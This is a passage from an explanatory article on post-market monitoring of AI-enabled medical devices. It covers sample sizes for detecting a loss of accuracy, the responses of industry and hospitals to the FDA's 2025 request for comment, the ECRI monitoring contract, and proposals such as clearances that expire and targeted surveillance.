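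Now suppose experts establish independently which events were real, and somebody counts how many the detector caught. The test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time if nothing has changed, and should catch the fall 80% of the time. The standard formula for the number of true events needed is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.15 × 0.85)) ÷ (0.15 − 0.05)]² ≈ 44

The 0.05 and 0.15 are the old and new miss rates, and 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve for the chosen 5% and 80%. The formula is an approximation because it ignores that misses come in whole numbers. An exact calculation gives 52 events, with an alarm at six or more misses. A detector that still catches 95% would set off this alarm about 4.5% of the time, and one that catches 85% would set it off about 81% of the time.

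Detecting the same fall from reports, with the same reliability, would take about 6,000 true events. The fall would raise the expected number of reports from three to nine, and the alarm would sound at seven. Even this assumes that the FDA knows how many true events there were and that people keep reporting 1% of misses. A news story that tripled the reporting rate would produce the same rise in reports as the fall in sensitivity.

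More reporting would help, but not enough. If clinicians reported one miss in ten instead of one in 100, the FDA would still need about 600 true events. For this kind of failure, a few dozen cases with known answers are more useful than thousands for which the FDA waits for complaints.

The figure of 52 true events applies to a single check of one overall rate. A maker that repeated the test every month on new events would have about a 42% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it would need a stricter threshold and a larger sample. Checking five groups of patients separately would require 52 true events from each group.

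### The cost of finding out the truth

If one in five of the pauses flagged by an implanted monitor is real, experts must read about 260 flagged recordings to find 52 true events. That takes about 17 hours if two experts each spend two minutes on every recording. Flagged recordings don't include the events the detector missed, so the experts must also check cases it didn't flag. If a program screens scans for a cancer present in one patient in 200, finding 52 cancers means reading about 10,400 scans, which takes nearly 700 hours at the same speed. Even the experts would be unable to see some of those cancers, which would be found only months later through a biopsy or a second scan.

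In the meantime, makers and hospitals can monitor less expensive measures. A company could track the strength of the heart signals its network receives. If the share of weak signals rises from a tenth to half, engineers have a reason to investigate before anyone has labelled a recording. The company could also track how often the network reports a pause. A fall in sensitivity from 95% to 85% would cut the number of detections by about a tenth, but the same drop would occur if patients had a tenth fewer pauses. Neither measure shows whether the network's answers have become worse, and finding that out requires paying experts to check them.

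### Makers or hospitals

The FDA asked for advice on these problems on 30 September 2025, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The agency wrote in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that makers test many AI-enabled devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, and that such tests "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked what people already measure once a device is in use, where their data come from, what prompts them to look more closely and what they do when performance falls. It was particularly interested in methods already working on a large scale. The request proposed no new rules, and comments closed on 1 December.

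Device makers mostly saw no need for a new monitoring system. Two trade groups, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, and the endoscope maker Olympus argued that existing quality rules were enough, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Those rules already require makers to collect feedback, handle complaints and correct faulty products. Olympus added that makers also study device logs.

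This would avoid duplicate paperwork, and a company could build a good monitoring programme within the existing rules. But complaints, like adverse event reports, depend on someone noticing an error. Device logs record the network's output but not whether it was correct.

Hospitals wanted manufacturers to monitor AI-enabled devices in use. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) said vendors must be responsible for "the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell". The association asked for standards that set performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to tell users the results. It also wanted new fields in MAUDE for unstable answers and for differences between the training data and the patients a device serves. It said many rural hospitals have not bought AI because they have no staff to monitor it. Vaidya's *Developers,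 not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that provider groups made a similar case about generative AI that year, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own products.

The hospitals have the better argument on cost. One 17-hour expert reading by the maker could serve all its customers, whereas 500 hospitals each doing their own check would spend 8,500 hours. Hospitals might still end up paying, since the association itself says vendors often pass on the FDA's application fees through higher prices.

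However, makers often lack the information they would need to check whether their software is still accurate. A company that sells software for reading scans has the software's output, but the hospital has the biopsy results that would show whether that output was correct. Makers also have little incentive to check. A company that tests a sample and finds a decline may have to warn its customers and begin a recall, while a competitor that doesn't test has no findings to disclose. If makers do the checking, somebody else should choose the sample or audit the results.

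### Registries and the ECRI contract

A single hospital may see too few events to judge a device. A hospital with 26 true pauses a year would need two years to collect 52, while ten such hospitals pooling their data would need about ten weeks. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) supported such data sharing and continuous monitoring in its reply to the FDA (AMIA's *Washington Download* (2025)).

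Pooling can also hide a local problem. If sensitivity falls to 85% at one of the ten hospitals and stays at 95% at the others, the pooled figure drops only to 94%. A registry therefore has to compare hospitals as well as pool their data, and each hospital needs enough checked events for that comparison.

In August 2026, the patient-safety organisation ECRI extended its problem reporting network to errors involving AI (ECRI, 2026). On 3 December, it announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real use (ECRI, 2026). Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the contract at a conference in November and was looking for hospitals to help design the method. He gave no timetable or contract value, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

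*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a group of hospitals will supply 12 months of data for public dashboards and independent evaluations, and that recruitment runs until March 2027. If the 12 months begin after recruitment ends, complete results will not be available before spring 2028.

The contract goes further than a reporting network because it could produce rates based on a known number of patients. The usefulness of these rates will depend largely on how the hospitals establish the right answers and on which hospitals join. The hospitals that volunteer are likely to be large centres with their own AI staff, and a device may do worse in the rural hospitals that the American Hospital Association described.

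Someone also has to act when monitoring shows a decline. Schabacker told the conference that hospitals should decide in advance who has the authority to take a device out of use. He doubted that a clinician's brief glance at an X-ray offers much protection if nobody measures how often it catches a serious error.

### Clearances that lapse without new evidence

A clearance could also expire after five years unless the maker shows that the device still works, as Tinglong Dai suggested after studying early recalls. At present the device stays on sale until someone shows that it is unsafe, so the maker loses nothing when evidence is lacking. An expiry date would give the maker a reason to pay for that evidence.

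Its effect would depend on what counts as proof. Lunde found that only 12 of 1,357 AI-enabled devices had posted results from a registered prospective trial, and only three had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. If the FDA demanded evidence of that kind, nearly every device on the list would lose its clearance. The FDA could instead accept a sample of recent cases with independently checked answers, which would show whether the device is still accurate but not whether patients are better off.

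The FDA would have to review the new evidence. With five-year clearances, the 331 AI-enabled devices it authorized in 2025 could all come up for renewal in 2030, on top of that year's new applications. A small company might let a useful product lapse because the study would cost more than the product earns. A lapsed approval could stop new sales of an implant, but patients who already have one would still need a maker willing to support it.

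Trade groups that oppose any separate system for AI would presumably oppose this one. The American Hospital Association instead favours letting a maker that commits to a detailed monitoring plan get several uses of its product cleared under fewer applications. That would reward monitoring without threatening to remove a device, but the FDA would need some way to respond if the maker neglected the plan after clearance.

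### Monitoring only the unpredictable devices

In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper from the Paragon Health Institute think tank, Coleman and Pencina (2025) propose cutting costs by monitoring fewer devices. Pencina is the chief data scientist at Duke University's health system. The paper defines an unpredictable device as one that may give different outputs for the same input, either immediately or after a long interval. Extra surveillance would apply only to unpredictable devices that could also do meaningful harm. Other devices would stay under the ordinary safety rules.

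Each device under surveillance would get one of two kinds of check. For a device that keeps learning from new data, the maker's original test would be rerun at lengthening intervals, without labelling new cases. This would expose unstable devices early and reduce testing of stable ones over time. For a device whose design involves chance, such as one that uses a large language model, hospitals would use their electronic records to collect wrong outputs, safety events and signs of decline. Hospitals with the same device would share summary figures through a registry, which would alert the maker and the FDA to bad trends.

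Coleman and Pencina argue that monitoring every device would add costs that only large hospitals can afford, and could delay life-saving devices. Their objection is serious because many programs on the FDA's list could do little harm even if they became less accurate.

But Coleman and Pencina's definition leaves out the failure in the detection example. A locked network is predictable by that definition, yet its sensitivity can fall from 95% to 85% because the recordings have changed. If the maker repeated the original test, the network would get the same score as when the FDA cleared it. Coleman and Pencina do allow for further testing on hospitals' own data, and they count gaps in the training data as a source of unpredictability, so their definition could cover some locked networks. Read strictly, though, it would exclude Abbott's and Medtronic's networks for heart monitors and probably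 most of the FDA's list.

The monitoring system Coleman and Pencina propose would be voluntary, but they expect fear of lawsuits to persuade makers to join. American law often shields a device's maker if a doctor who was properly informed of the risks chose the device for the patient. Coleman and Pencina argue that this defence would fail for complex AI whose risks a doctor cannot fully assess. The threat of lawsuits could lead a cautious company to join, but it could also deter one, because an injured patient's lawyer would ask to see any record of declining accuracy.

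### The FDA's own capacity

Any of these schemes needs a regulator that can check whether makers comply. Section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order a maker to collect and analyse data on a device already on sale. The section covers devices implanted for more than a year and devices whose failure would probably cause serious harm, among others, so it fits a defibrillator better than a program that labels scans. According to Coleman and Pencina, the FDA has said that this authority is limited and that it lacks the resources to do much more of this surveillance. They add that Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, said the agency could not monitor AI after sale without help from the private sector.

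In 2025 the FDA also lost some of the AI scientists who had looked for declining performance. The contract with ECRI may be a sensible response because ECRI already works with hospitals, but it gives the agency data and not the staff to act on them.

Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that Britain, the European Union and the United States all shifted more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use during 2026. The FDA (2026) continued this shift in August by asking about monitoring in its discussion paper on generative AI. Harvey warns that a network's performance can decline unnoticed for months, and that patients will benefit only if regulators enforce the monitoring and somebody funds it.

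### Implants and image-reading software

Implanted heart monitors have an advantage here because they already send recordings to the maker's servers, where experts can check a sample of those the network discarded. The experts can usually tell from the recording whether there was a pause, so they have the right answer within days and don't need to wait for a biopsy. The maker also knows which version of the network handled each recording and which implant model it came from, details that adverse event reports often omit. The central review programme for US veterans shows that someone other than the maker can do this kind of work on a large scale.

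Software that reads scans is harder to check. The scans and the later diagnoses usually stay in hospitals' own systems, often in separate ones. Patients whose scans the software marks as suspicious get more tests, while those whose scans it marks as normal often get none, so its false alarms are easier to find than its misses. But a radiologist usually reads the same scan, so a hospital could count how often the two disagree and send those cases to a second radiologist. This would miss cancers that both overlooked, and it works only if the first radiologist reads the scan before seeing the software's result.

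The advantage of implants is also limited because a heart monitor sends only the episodes that its written rule flagged, plus some routine data. If the rule misses a pause, there may be no recording to check, and even a perfect audit of the network would not reveal the missed pause. The maker could program the implant to save short stretches of signal at random times. These would show whether the signal was getting weaker, but they would rarely catch a pause, and each transmission would use some of the battery.

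The problem would be worst in a defibrillator with a learned component that decided when to give a shock. If the device failed to recognise a fatal rhythm, it might store nothing, and the doctor might attribute the death to heart disease. The maker could still learn what happened from the device, but only if the device had kept a continuous record of the last few minutes and somebody sent it back.
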